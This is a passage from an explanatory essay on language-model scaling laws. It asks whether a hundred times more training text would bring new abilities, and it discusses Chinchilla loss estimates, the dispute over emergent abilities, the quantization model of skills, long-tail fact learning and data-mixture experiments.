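A developer could reduce compute further by keeping the model at 1.8 trillion parameters and adding only text, which would take about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Shrinking the model to 100 billion parameters would reduce that to about 2 × 10²⁷, but most of the benefit would disappear. Training this smaller model on 3,600 trillion tokens would take more than five times as much compute as training the 1.8-trillion-parameter model on 36 trillion. Its loss would be about the same under the published constants and clearly higher under the refitted ones.

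Whether a developer runs short of text or computation first therefore depends on the size of the model. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters should learn from about 216 trillion tokens, slightly more than the highest estimate for the usable indexed web. By their figures, that would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 300 times Llama 3's total, so a developer following the efficient ratio of tokens to parameters would run short of computation first. But training a model with 100 billion parameters on 200 trillion tokens would take only about three times as much computation as Llama 3, so a developer who wants small models would run short of text first.

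### Was text the real limit?

In the widely read 2022 post *chinchilla's wild implications*, the blogger nostalgebraist used Hoffmann's formula to argue that language models were limited by text rather than model size. By the formula, Gopher's limited size (280 billion parameters) added only 0.05 nats to its prediction error, while its limited text (300 billion tokens) added 0.25. Nostalgebraist argued that developers would have to build extremely large models only if something stopped them from using more text, which would be a great loss. He also complained that the literature was too vague to show whether general text was running out, and that specialised text such as code was very scarce compared with the gains more of it could bring.

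Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web summary of the refit, lists the post among works that relied on Hoffmann's original fit. With the refitted constants, Gopher's size term is still 0.05 but its text term drops to 0.13, so the conclusion holds for Gopher by a smaller margin.

Developers then trained models on more text per parameter, though partly to make small models that are cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter. Many later models have far more than 20, which is the best ratio only if training is the sole expense.

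The largest models kept growing as well. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP imply a model of about 420 billion parameters, more than twice the size of GPT-3. With the published constants, limited text still added more to that model's prediction error (0.084 nats) than limited size did (0.045). With the refitted constants, limited text added less (0.032 nats) than limited size (0.044). These figures are rough because Llama 3's text and tokenizer differ from Hoffmann's. They suggest that nostalgebraist was right about the models of 2022, but that text had probably stopped being the main limit on the largest models by 2024.

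### More of which text?

The formula mainly assumes that the added text comes from the same mixture as the old text and that developers measure the loss on that mixture too. The unused text, much of it email, messages and social media posts, comes from a different mixture. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token only once, although later researchers, including Qin and colleagues, have extended it to repeated text.

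If the new text is worse than the old, the loss will fall by less than the formula predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger collections to help only if the quality was high. If the new text is different but no worse, the effect depends on which text is used to measure the loss. A trillion tokens of court records might greatly improve the prediction of court records but hardly change the loss on ordinary web pages. The Delphi models learned from an English-heavy web mixture with no multilingual coverage, so even a perfect forecast of their loss would apply only to more text of that kind.

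The formula also predicts only the average loss, which can hide a large improvement on a few tokens. A fall of 0.019 nats could mean that the model gives every correct token about 2% more probability. It could also mean that the probability stays the same for 99% of tokens and rises more than sixfold for the other 1%, which might happen if the model learned a new subject.

Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla gives some idea of how much test scores improved with a fall of this size in the past. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.057 nats lower than Gopher's using the published constants, and 0.026 nats lower using the refitted ones. In both cases, this is slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundred times more text for a model of fixed size. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On a harder reading test, taken from school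 exams, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and Gopher 71.6%. The gains were uneven. In high-school mathematics, where guessing would give 25%, Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 24%, but in college mathematics Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher, at 32% against 37%.

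## Can small gains in prediction produce new abilities?

Small gains in prediction can produce new abilities. The loss is an average over tokens of very uneven difficulty, so a small drop can reflect a large improvement on a few hard ones. Many tasks also require the model to get a long run of tokens right, so a small improvement on each token can noticeably raise the success rate. But nobody can yet reliably predict which abilities a given drop in loss will bring, and researchers still disagree about how sudden earlier gains were.

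### Where the remaining error is

Most tokens are easy to predict. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters. These open models were all trained on roughly the same 300 billion tokens. Losses close to zero, where the model was nearly certain of the correct token, were by far the most common. These tokens contributed little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses between about 3.5 and 7 nats, where the model gave the correct token a probability between 3% and 0.1%.

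A model has little room to improve on easy tokens. If it already gives the right token a probability of 99.9%, perfect prediction would lower the loss on that token by only 0.001 nats. A hundred times more text is predicted to lower the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats, so most of that drop would have to come from harder tokens. Some of these, such as a stranger's surname, are impossible to guess from the context.

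Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens from their smallest model to their largest. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They had only one model of each size, so chance may explain some of the sudden drops.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above it. The paper collects dozens of examples, many from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. On the MMLU exam questions, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while versions trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Some techniques also worked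 only in large models. Getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on mathematical word problems only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP.

One of their examples shows the risk of reading too much into a model's failure. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance when it was shown a single solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training method was the cause, and they suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without such a change.

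Most of this evidence is about larger models, not more text. Wei and colleagues plotted scores against computation and model size but not against the amount of text, because in many families every model had learned from the same number of tokens. A few of their cases suggest that text matters. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tests where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. This may be because PaLM had learned from more code and more languages than LaMDA, but its design was also different.

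In the 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench appeared under one of two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the expected text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first in a multiple-choice question. Neither gives credit for coming close, so a model can improve steadily for a long time before its score moves.

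"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of how answers are scored. Four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. With exact scoring, accuracy on the longer answers stayed near zero in the smaller models and then rose sharply. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image models. A network's error in reconstructing pictures shrank smoothly as the network grew, but when they counted a picture as a success only if its error was below a cut-off, the ability seemed to arrive suddenly.

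Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tests, they found that as small models grew, they gave the right answers more probability while their scores stayed at chance. They thought scoring explained emergence at most in part, because some abilities also emerged in classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and errors cannot accumulate. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that a single choice is still marked either right or wrong. LaMDA's sudden gains on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They concluded that some of the published examples were artefacts, not that emergence never happens. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested.

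### Fifty steps in a row

All-or-nothing scoring is often the right kind for people who use a model, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. Schaeffer and colleagues give the formula behind the earlier example of a hundred-step job. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets all L tokens right with probability p^L, and the same holds for steps:

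| Accuracy per step | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Tasks with no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

The middle column improves smoothly while the last column rises sharply, though both describe the same model. Increasing accuracy per step from 95% to 99% removes two mistakes per task on average and raises the success rate from about 8% to 61%.

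This is a change in reliability, one of the three senses of "qualitative" set out earlier. The model has not gained a general skill, because it could already do each step. Nor is this quite a task it used to fail, since it already succeeded one time in thirteen, although a tester who tried only ten tasks might well have seen no successes. A success rate of 61% is still too low for work that nobody checks. If the results are easy to check, though, a user would need fewer than two attempts on average instead of thirteen, which could make the model worth using.

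If each step is a single token, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.041 nats, which is within the range predicted for a hundred times more text. With the refitted constants, the predicted fall is 0.019 nats, which would raise accuracy on each step from 95% to about 97% and the success rate to 20%. These figures are only illustrations, because the predicted falls are for the average token, and predictions of the tokens that matter for a task might improve much more or much less.

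Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a task contains a step that the model cannot do, getting better at the other steps will not let it complete the task. But a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do better than the formula predicts.

### A threshold in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests whether loss predicts test scores better than size does. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave each model 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or with more text. If this holds generally, the evidence on emergence from larger models also applies to models trained on more text, provided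 the extra text lowers the loss as much as the extra parameters do.

On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of math word problems in both English and Chinese. On these, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its scores rose gradually. The smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, were still close to chance on all four after training on up to 500 billion tokens. Longer runs, on up to 3 trillion tokens, brought the loss of models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters below that threshold. This is close to direct evidence that more text can give a model of fixed size a new ability, although the longer runs also used more computation.

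To check whether scoring could explain the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold was still there. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than a model would get by giving all four options equal probability. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore only mean that a model is becoming less confident in its wrong guesses. This weakens the argument from LaMDA's results but not the one from the arithmetic experiments. Probably some of the published jumps were artefacts of scoring, while some abilities really do appear only past a threshold.

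A further fall in loss of 0.02 to 0.05 nats would produce a new ability of this kind only if the ability's threshold happened to lie in the small gap between the old loss and the new one. Du and colleagues warn that new tipping points are not guaranteed at larger scales. Their loss figure of 2.2 can't be used to find the next tipping point in other models, because loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it.

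### Predicting abilities from the loss

If models with the same loss have the same abilities, a developer might be able to estimate a future model's abilities from its predicted loss. dynomight tried this by plotting loss against BIG-Bench scores, but found only three models that had been trained on the same text and given the same tests, and told readers not to trust the resulting curve.

The results were still poor with much more data. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, rose and fell again, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or took off suddenly. The 39% includes only tests on which progress was easy to predict, so it leaves out those where models improved suddenly.

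The relationship between loss and test scores also depended on the text used to measure the loss. On a common-sense test called HellaSwag, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text, but one collection looked much better than the other when loss was measured on computer code. On a question-answering test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better. Small details of a test could matter too. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which gave the models a different number of answer choices.

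These results are compatible with Du's, because two models with the same loss can have the same abilities even if no one can predict what those abilities will be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and cites earlier work showing that loss and ability correspond across different model designs and even different tokenizers, as long as the training text is the same.

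That condition would probably not hold for a hundred times more text, because the unused text is a different mixture from the text already used. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same amount of computation on different mixtures of text can get different test results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliably predicting task performance as a challenge. So even a developer who knew exactly how far the loss would fall would not know which tasks the model would learn.

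### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud and colleagues proposed a model of learning in which the loss falls smoothly even though each ability arrives suddenly. They suppose that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A language model either has a given skill or lacks it. Some skills help with far more predictions than others, and the model learns those first.

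Rank the skills from the most used to the least used. The share of predictions that need the skill at rank k follows a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(1+a)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a is a positive constant. If a model has learned the first n skills, it makes avoidable errors only on predictions that need a later one. Adding up the shares of all the later skills gives

avoidable loss ∝ n^−a

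The next step is to find how n depends on the amount of text. A training set of D tokens contains about D × p_k examples of skill k. Suppose the model learns a skill once it has seen some fixed number of examples. The last skill it learns is the one that only just reaches this number, so D × n^−(1+a) is constant, and

n ∝ D^(1/(1+a))

Putting this into the formula for the avoidable loss gives

avoidable loss ∝ D^(−a/(1+a))

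The loss therefore falls as a power of the amount of text D, as in Hoffmann's formula, with exponent b = a/(1+a). Since 1/(1+a) = 1 − b, the number of skills grows as D^(1−b).

Hoffmann's published exponent for text is 0.28, so a is about 0.39. With a hundred times more text, a model would learn about 27 times as many skills (100^0.72). The new skills are all rarer than the old ones, and the last to be learned are a hundred times rarer than the rarest skill the model had before. If only four times as much good text exists, as the comparison with the indexed web suggested, the model would learn 2.7 times as many skills.

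Suppose a model has learned a million skills, a number chosen only for illustration. With a hundred times more text, it would learn about 26 million more. But fewer than three predictions in a thousand would need any of the new skills, so the average loss would barely fall.

In this account, the increase from GPT-3's text to Qwen3's, a factor of 120, would have multiplied the number of skills by about 31, and another factor of 100 would multiply it by 27. Yet by the published constants, the second increase lowers the loss by only a quarter as much as the first. Models would therefore keep learning new skills as the loss curve flattens, which partly supports people who expect new abilities, but each new skill would matter less often, at least for predicting text, which partly supports those who expect refinement. Many of the skills might also be single obscure facts, which few people would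 call a new kind of ability.

Some tasks need several skills at once, and a model can do them only when it has learned all of those skills. A rare skill can therefore matter more than its frequency suggests. This may also explain why progress is sudden on some tests and gradual on others. If the skills a test needs have similar frequencies, the model learns them at about the same time and its score jumps, whereas very different frequencies make the score rise gradually.

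### How well the evidence supports this model

The model works well on an artificial problem that Michaud and colleagues designed to fit it. They gave small neural networks 500 tasks. Each input contained a code for the task and a string of 100 ones and zeros, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The positions were different for every task, so learning one task did not help with another. Some tasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. Larger networks and networks trained on more examples learned more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

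The evidence from real language models is much weaker. To look for separate skills in the smallest Pythia model, the team took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly. They calculated how training on each token would change the model's parameters, and grouped tokens with similar effects. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The team measured −1.24 and estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but is not a strong test of it.

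As Michaud and colleagues say, the riskiest assumption in their theory is that skills are discrete. The Pythia models' predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than all at once. The researchers can explain this by supposing that most predictions use many skills, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. The theory also treats skills as independent, although some probably have to be learned before others.

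The exponents give another reason for doubt. Under the theory, a is also the exponent for model size, so the exponent for text must be smaller than the one for size. Hoffmann's published values (0.28 for text and 0.34 for size) meet this condition and are fairly close to the predicted relation, but the refitted values (0.366 for text and 0.348 for size) do not meet it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds a similar problem with the number of training steps, for which the theory usually predicts too small an exponent.

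The factor of 27 is therefore a rough illustration. It would be about 19 with the refitted exponent for text, 13 with Qin's, and about 70 with the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for Pythia. Slower progress in the loss goes with more new skills because a small exponent means that a larger share of predictions depends on rare skills. The model can learn many of them and still have much of its error left.

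### Does anything guarantee further abilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that no regular pattern guarantees new abilities, and better measurement may not overcome this objection. They point out in AI Snake Oil that a smoothly improving score would make an ability predictable, but such scores are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. They conclude that no one can predict which abilities, if any, the next tenfold increase will bring.

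The best reply is that the loss itself falls predictably. As long as the loss on unseen text keeps falling, the model must be learning something new. If Michaud and colleagues are right, it steadily learns new skills until no avoidable error remains. They suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because it gives a reason to expect that models will keep learning, but not that they will learn anything people would notice or want. It also depends on a theory that has good support only on an artificial problem. Even if the theory is right, a model learns skills in an order that depends on how often they help to predict text, which may have little to do with how useful they are. A skill that would be very valuable to a scientist but almost never helps to predict the next word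 would come very late, or not at all.

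## Would the unused text teach anything the used text does not?

Even if a model keeps learning as its loss falls, what it learns depends on what the added text contains. More pages from the public web would probably improve a model's knowledge of rare subjects more than they would teach it new kinds of task. There is much less evidence about other kinds of text, such as private records of people's work, and the argument that new text would resemble the text already used is weakest for these kinds.

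### Tasks, nursery rhymes and textbooks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more text will eventually stop helping, because they doubt that models can do much beyond the tasks in their training text. As evidence, their 2024 book AI Snake Oil noted that models did poorly on tests of how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar skills. Those results are weak evidence about current models because they date from 2024 or earlier.

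The argument also assumes that the used text already contains every task found in the unused text, and they give no evidence for this. If the assumption is false, their doubts about models become a reason to look for new text, because pretraining could teach the missing tasks only through text that demonstrates them. They mention a small example, writing that companies train on YouTube transcripts because these help models learn what spoken conversation looks like, and that the volume of text matters little.

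The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument with an imaginary model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would not become more capable. Ord thinks the web may be like this. He says models at GPT-4's level have already learned from most of the books ever written, so adding more Reddit comments wouldn't make much difference.

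His example shows a problem with the claim that a falling loss guarantees further learning. The imaginary model learns something new only about nursery rhymes. Its loss falls because the developer measures it on a mixture that includes them, but its loss on Wikipedia might not fall.

The comparison between nursery rhymes and Reddit is less convincing. Nursery rhymes have a small vocabulary and few subjects, while Reddit users discuss engine repairs, tax forms and rare illnesses. Much of what they write is repetitive, but a model could keep learning from it for far longer. Ord may also overestimate how many books models have been trained on, since even the largest scanned collections hold only a fraction of the text in all books.

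The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in November 2024, compared a model to a student. He argued that someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics books knows a good deal of economics, and that reading a hundred more would not even double that knowledge. He suspected the same was true of biochemistry and accounting.

Textbooks suit Sumner's argument unusually well because they all cover roughly the same syllabus. A student who instead read a century of newspapers and the financial accounts of a thousand companies would learn a lot that no textbook contains, though perhaps not much more economic theory. Sumner's conclusion therefore depends on whether the unused text is more like the textbooks or the newspapers.

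The writer gwern replied in the comments that nobody in the field should have been surprised by diminishing returns, because researchers had measured them from the start and used them to plan their models. He also listed text he thought developers could still get, including centuries of newspaper archives, the BBC's archives, and Twitter, which Common Crawl leaves out. His list shows that developers had not run out of text, but it doesn't show that the remaining text would teach models anything new.

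### How often a model must see a fact

Models learn common facts much better than rare ones, so it is not enough to ask whether a training set contains a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using two sets of factual questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

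The counts are rough. Only a third of the 300 sampled documents the team read contained enough information to answer the question. But the pattern does not seem to be explained by questions about rare facts being harder, because people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the number of documents causes the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. They then removed the documents relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained another model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because the first model had hardly learned those facts.

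BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If the same pattern held when a whole collection grew, a hundred times more text of the same mixture would raise accuracy on a fact with 10 relevant documents from 25% to about 45%. The fourfold increase that the indexed web might offer would add about 6 points. Kandpal and colleagues also expected only small gains from making training sets about five times larger. These estimates may be too high, because a model trained on more text also has more facts to store in the same number of parameters.

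Models that connect pictures with words follow a similar pattern. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 34 such models, some that recognise images and some that generate them, and counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. Each time the number of examples of a concept was multiplied by the same factor, performance on that concept rose by about the same amount. This was still true after the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million.

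The paper describes recognition models as needing exponentially more data for linear gains. This is less bad than it sounds, because each tenfold increase in examples helps about as much as the last, whereas each tenfold increase in text lowers a language model's loss by less than the last. Very rare concepts do stay hard, though. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake, recognition models scored up to 20 points lower than on a standard image test. The gap was smaller for more capable models, so the difficulty depended partly on the model.

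Both teams found that different collections cover subjects in similar proportions. Kandpal and colleagues ranked questions by how many relevant documents each of five text collections contained. The rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean they were identical. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between four image collections. These correlations are probably the best evidence that new text would resemble the old. They suggest that a larger crawl would contain more about every subject, but still far more about football than about wormsnakes.

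However, some of the text collections overlap. For example, the Pile contains pages from Common Crawl, the source of C4. Kandpal's questions are also about subjects that people write about in public. High correlations between public collections do not show that email or company records cover subjects in the same proportions.

### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Newer models store many more rare facts, but often fail to recall them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply the missing name or date when given the passage leading up to it. It counted as recalled if the model could answer direct questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first.

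Models struggled with rare facts mostly because they failed to recall what they had stored. The share of facts that the leading models had stored was only a few percentage points lower for rare facts than for popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

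The recall test was deliberately harder than the storage test, which explains some of the difference. A model passed the storage test if it usually succeeded at either of two tasks, but it had to answer four questions reliably to pass the recall test. Two of those questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend less on scale and more on helping models use what they have stored. That is reasonable for Wikipedia, which developers are likely to train on, but it does not apply to facts that appear only in documents no developer has collected, because a model cannot have stored them. More text might also help with familiar facts. Models in the study did worse when a question was unlike the text in which they had learned the answer, so reading about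 a fact in more varied contexts might make it easier to recall, though the study did not test this.

A model that has learned one account of something also may not have learned the others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, each with more than one documented answer. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer 97% to 98% of the time, but models often left out some of the answers. Among models that anyone can download, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every answer for only 5% of the questions on average. The best model with over a trillion parameters gave every answer for 52%.

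This suggests that a model needs enough parameters as well as enough text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar pattern in how models recall references to scientific papers. Larger models correctly recalled less-cited papers, but covering more obscure topics required disproportionately larger models. A small model might therefore learn little of the rare material even if it were trained on a hundred times more text.

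Models may not need to memorise isolated facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the models did much better, especially on questions about rare facts. A developer could therefore let a model search some of the unused text instead of training on it. Training would still matter for skills that no single document can teach, and perhaps for knowing what to search for.

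### What different kinds of text teach

Scaling laws hold only for a fixed mixture of training text, as *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out, so they cannot predict what a new kind of text would add. To measure that, researchers have to train models with and without the new text.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) divided the Pile into nine kinds of text. They left out one kind at a time and trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They then trained each model further to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table compares the models' average scores with those of a model trained on the whole Pile.

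| Text left out | Share of the collection | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 27% | −4.9 |
| Books | 7% | −2.8 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4 |
| Biomedical text | 15% | −1.4 |
| Legal text | 9% | −0.7 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.4 |
| Code | 19% | −0.2 |
| Academic text | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social text | 1% | +0.3 |

The comparison is imperfect because leaving out a larger source also leaves less text to train on, but that cannot explain all the differences. Code and academic text each made up a larger share of the collection than books, yet leaving them out had almost no effect on the average. So unused library books might be more valuable than their modest volume suggests, if the scans are accurate and the books are as varied as those in the Pile.

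None of the tests required programming, so the small effect of leaving out code does not mean that code teaches models little. Code may even partly explain why PaLM beat larger models on some of the tests mentioned earlier.

Specialised text helped with some specialised questions. Leaving out biomedical text lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8, more than leaving out anything else. But leaving out Common Crawl lowered biomedical scores by 4.6 and academic scores by 5.9, while leaving out academic text raised academic scores by 2.2. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the web and books already cover many academic subjects. They lacked the resources to repeat the experiments, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

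In a second experiment relevant to web archives, the same team trained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from various years. Models did worse when their training text was older or newer than the test, even after further training on text from the same period as the test. For example, models trained on the 2022 version did worse on tests from the Obama years than models trained on earlier versions. The effect was clear in models with 1.5 billion parameters but not in much smaller ones.

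Old web pages can teach a model some things about their period better than newer pages can. This helps anyone asking about that period, but it looks more like better knowledge than a new kind of ability. Developers can already use the older pages in Common Crawl, so new gains would have to come from pages it missed.

Longpre and colleagues used only English text, and they expect the mixture to matter even more for models in other languages. If a language is almost absent from a training set, adding even a small collection of text in it could enable a model to translate it tolerably. Speakers of that language would see a new ability, but the model might not reason any better in English.

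### Breadth for free

The experiments with the Pile are relevant to an older disagreement about where to look for text. In his 2020 post *the scaling inconsistency*, nostalgebraist argued that larger models would soon extract nearly everything they could from their training text, so developers would need more text for further progress. He thought little was left. He estimated that all of Common Crawl came to 410 billion tokens, and he expected that a much smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from other media as well. By the 2024 estimate, Common Crawl holds about 300 times as much text as he thought, though much of it is junk.

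One commenter worried about what would happen when general crawls ran out, because these crawls bring in a wide range of subjects, including some that researchers would never have thought to look for. If developers instead search for large specialised collections, they have to find each subject through effort or luck. On this view, adding a huge collection of code would improve a model's programming but do little for its other abilities.

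Another participant disagreed and gave GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a counterexample. People there also report faults, argue about solutions, organise protests and upload banned books. The participant expected a model trained on a few hundred gigabytes of GitHub to learn to reason and pick up new tasks, as it would from ordinary web pages, because software touches on so much of the world.

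Longpre's results support the first participant on question answering, since leaving out Common Crawl did far more damage than leaving out code. They do not refute the second, who was talking about reasoning, which these tests hardly measured. In any case, using the closed parts of the web would not force a developer to choose subjects by hand. People write private messages about almost everything, so a large collection of them would also be broad, if developers could lawfully use it.

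### What private text might add

Public text is mostly finished work. A scientific paper usually describes the experiment that succeeded, while the researchers' emails and notebooks may also record the failed attempts and why they changed their approach. To predict the next line of such a record, a model would have to anticipate what a skilled person does halfway through a task. Programmers publish unfinished work on GitHub, but few other professions do so on that scale.

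According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, argues that existing datasets barely represent most economically important skills. He says this makes models unreliable even at programming. One of his examples is complex data analysis in biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, succeeded only about 30% of the time. He expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion collecting data for specific skills.

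Ho has a financial interest in this claim, since he is starting a company that sells such data. A low success rate also does not prove that missing data is the cause. But his view fits a pattern he described to Fortune (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*). He thinks models have improved fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as proofs and programs, but says they are still poor at proposing experiments and recognising which results matter.

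If Ho is right, the unused text would not help much unless it contained the missing skills, and a larger crawl of finished articles might not contain them. Private records would come closer, but he points out that even if one can watch a person do a job well, it is hard to tell whether other choices would have turned out better or worse. An email thread may show that a company cancelled a project, but not what would have happened if the project had continued. A model could still learn to imitate the people in the thread, but reinforcement learning is harder because it requires some way to score the alternatives.

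Much skilled work also leaves no written record. Ho's planned products include data for everyday laboratory work, where researchers ask models to assess photographs of their experiments. Email could not fully replace those photographs. Much email is probably arrangements and small talk, so only a small part of it may be useful, even though it is the largest unused source.

Developers can also pay people to write what is missing. In his reply to Sumner, gwern suggested hiring graduate students and recent PhDs at $20 an hour to write a thousand good words. At $20 per thousand words, a billion dollars would buy 50 billion words, or about 67 billion tokens. That is less than 0.2% of Qwen3's training set, too little to matter if the new text resembled the rest. But in Kandpal's study, accuracy on factual questions more than doubled as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000. If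 skills work the same way, even a small collection could greatly improve skills that almost no existing text demonstrates.

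## Can the text already collected be made to teach more?

Developers can improve a model without finding new text, either by selecting more carefully from the text they have or by using more computation to learn from it. In small experiments, these methods have improved models as much as having several times more text would. They are much less certain to help the largest models as much, and they cannot add subjects missing from the existing text.

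### Choosing better text

Between 2019 and 2025, better text did more for small models than better training recipes, which cover a model's internal design and its training settings. In September 2026, researchers took one public recipe and one public text collection from each of those years and trained models on every combination. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one improved scores as much as using 12.0 times as much computation would have. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

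The scores came from ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Loss would have been an unfair measure, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training set. But the tests also favored some training sets over others. The Pile is larger and more varied than the 2019 collection, but models trained on it scored worse, probably because patents and court opinions do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

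Nearly all of the gain from newer collections must have come from the choice of text rather than the amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train on about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText, the 2019 collection, already held about 9 billion. Larger crawls could help only by giving filters more pages to choose from. OpenWebText consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while UltraFineWeb, the 2025 collection, consists of text selected by a program trained to recognise what improves models. Most of the newer collections are selections from Common Crawl, so this kind of progress makes better use of a fixed stock and will eventually run out.

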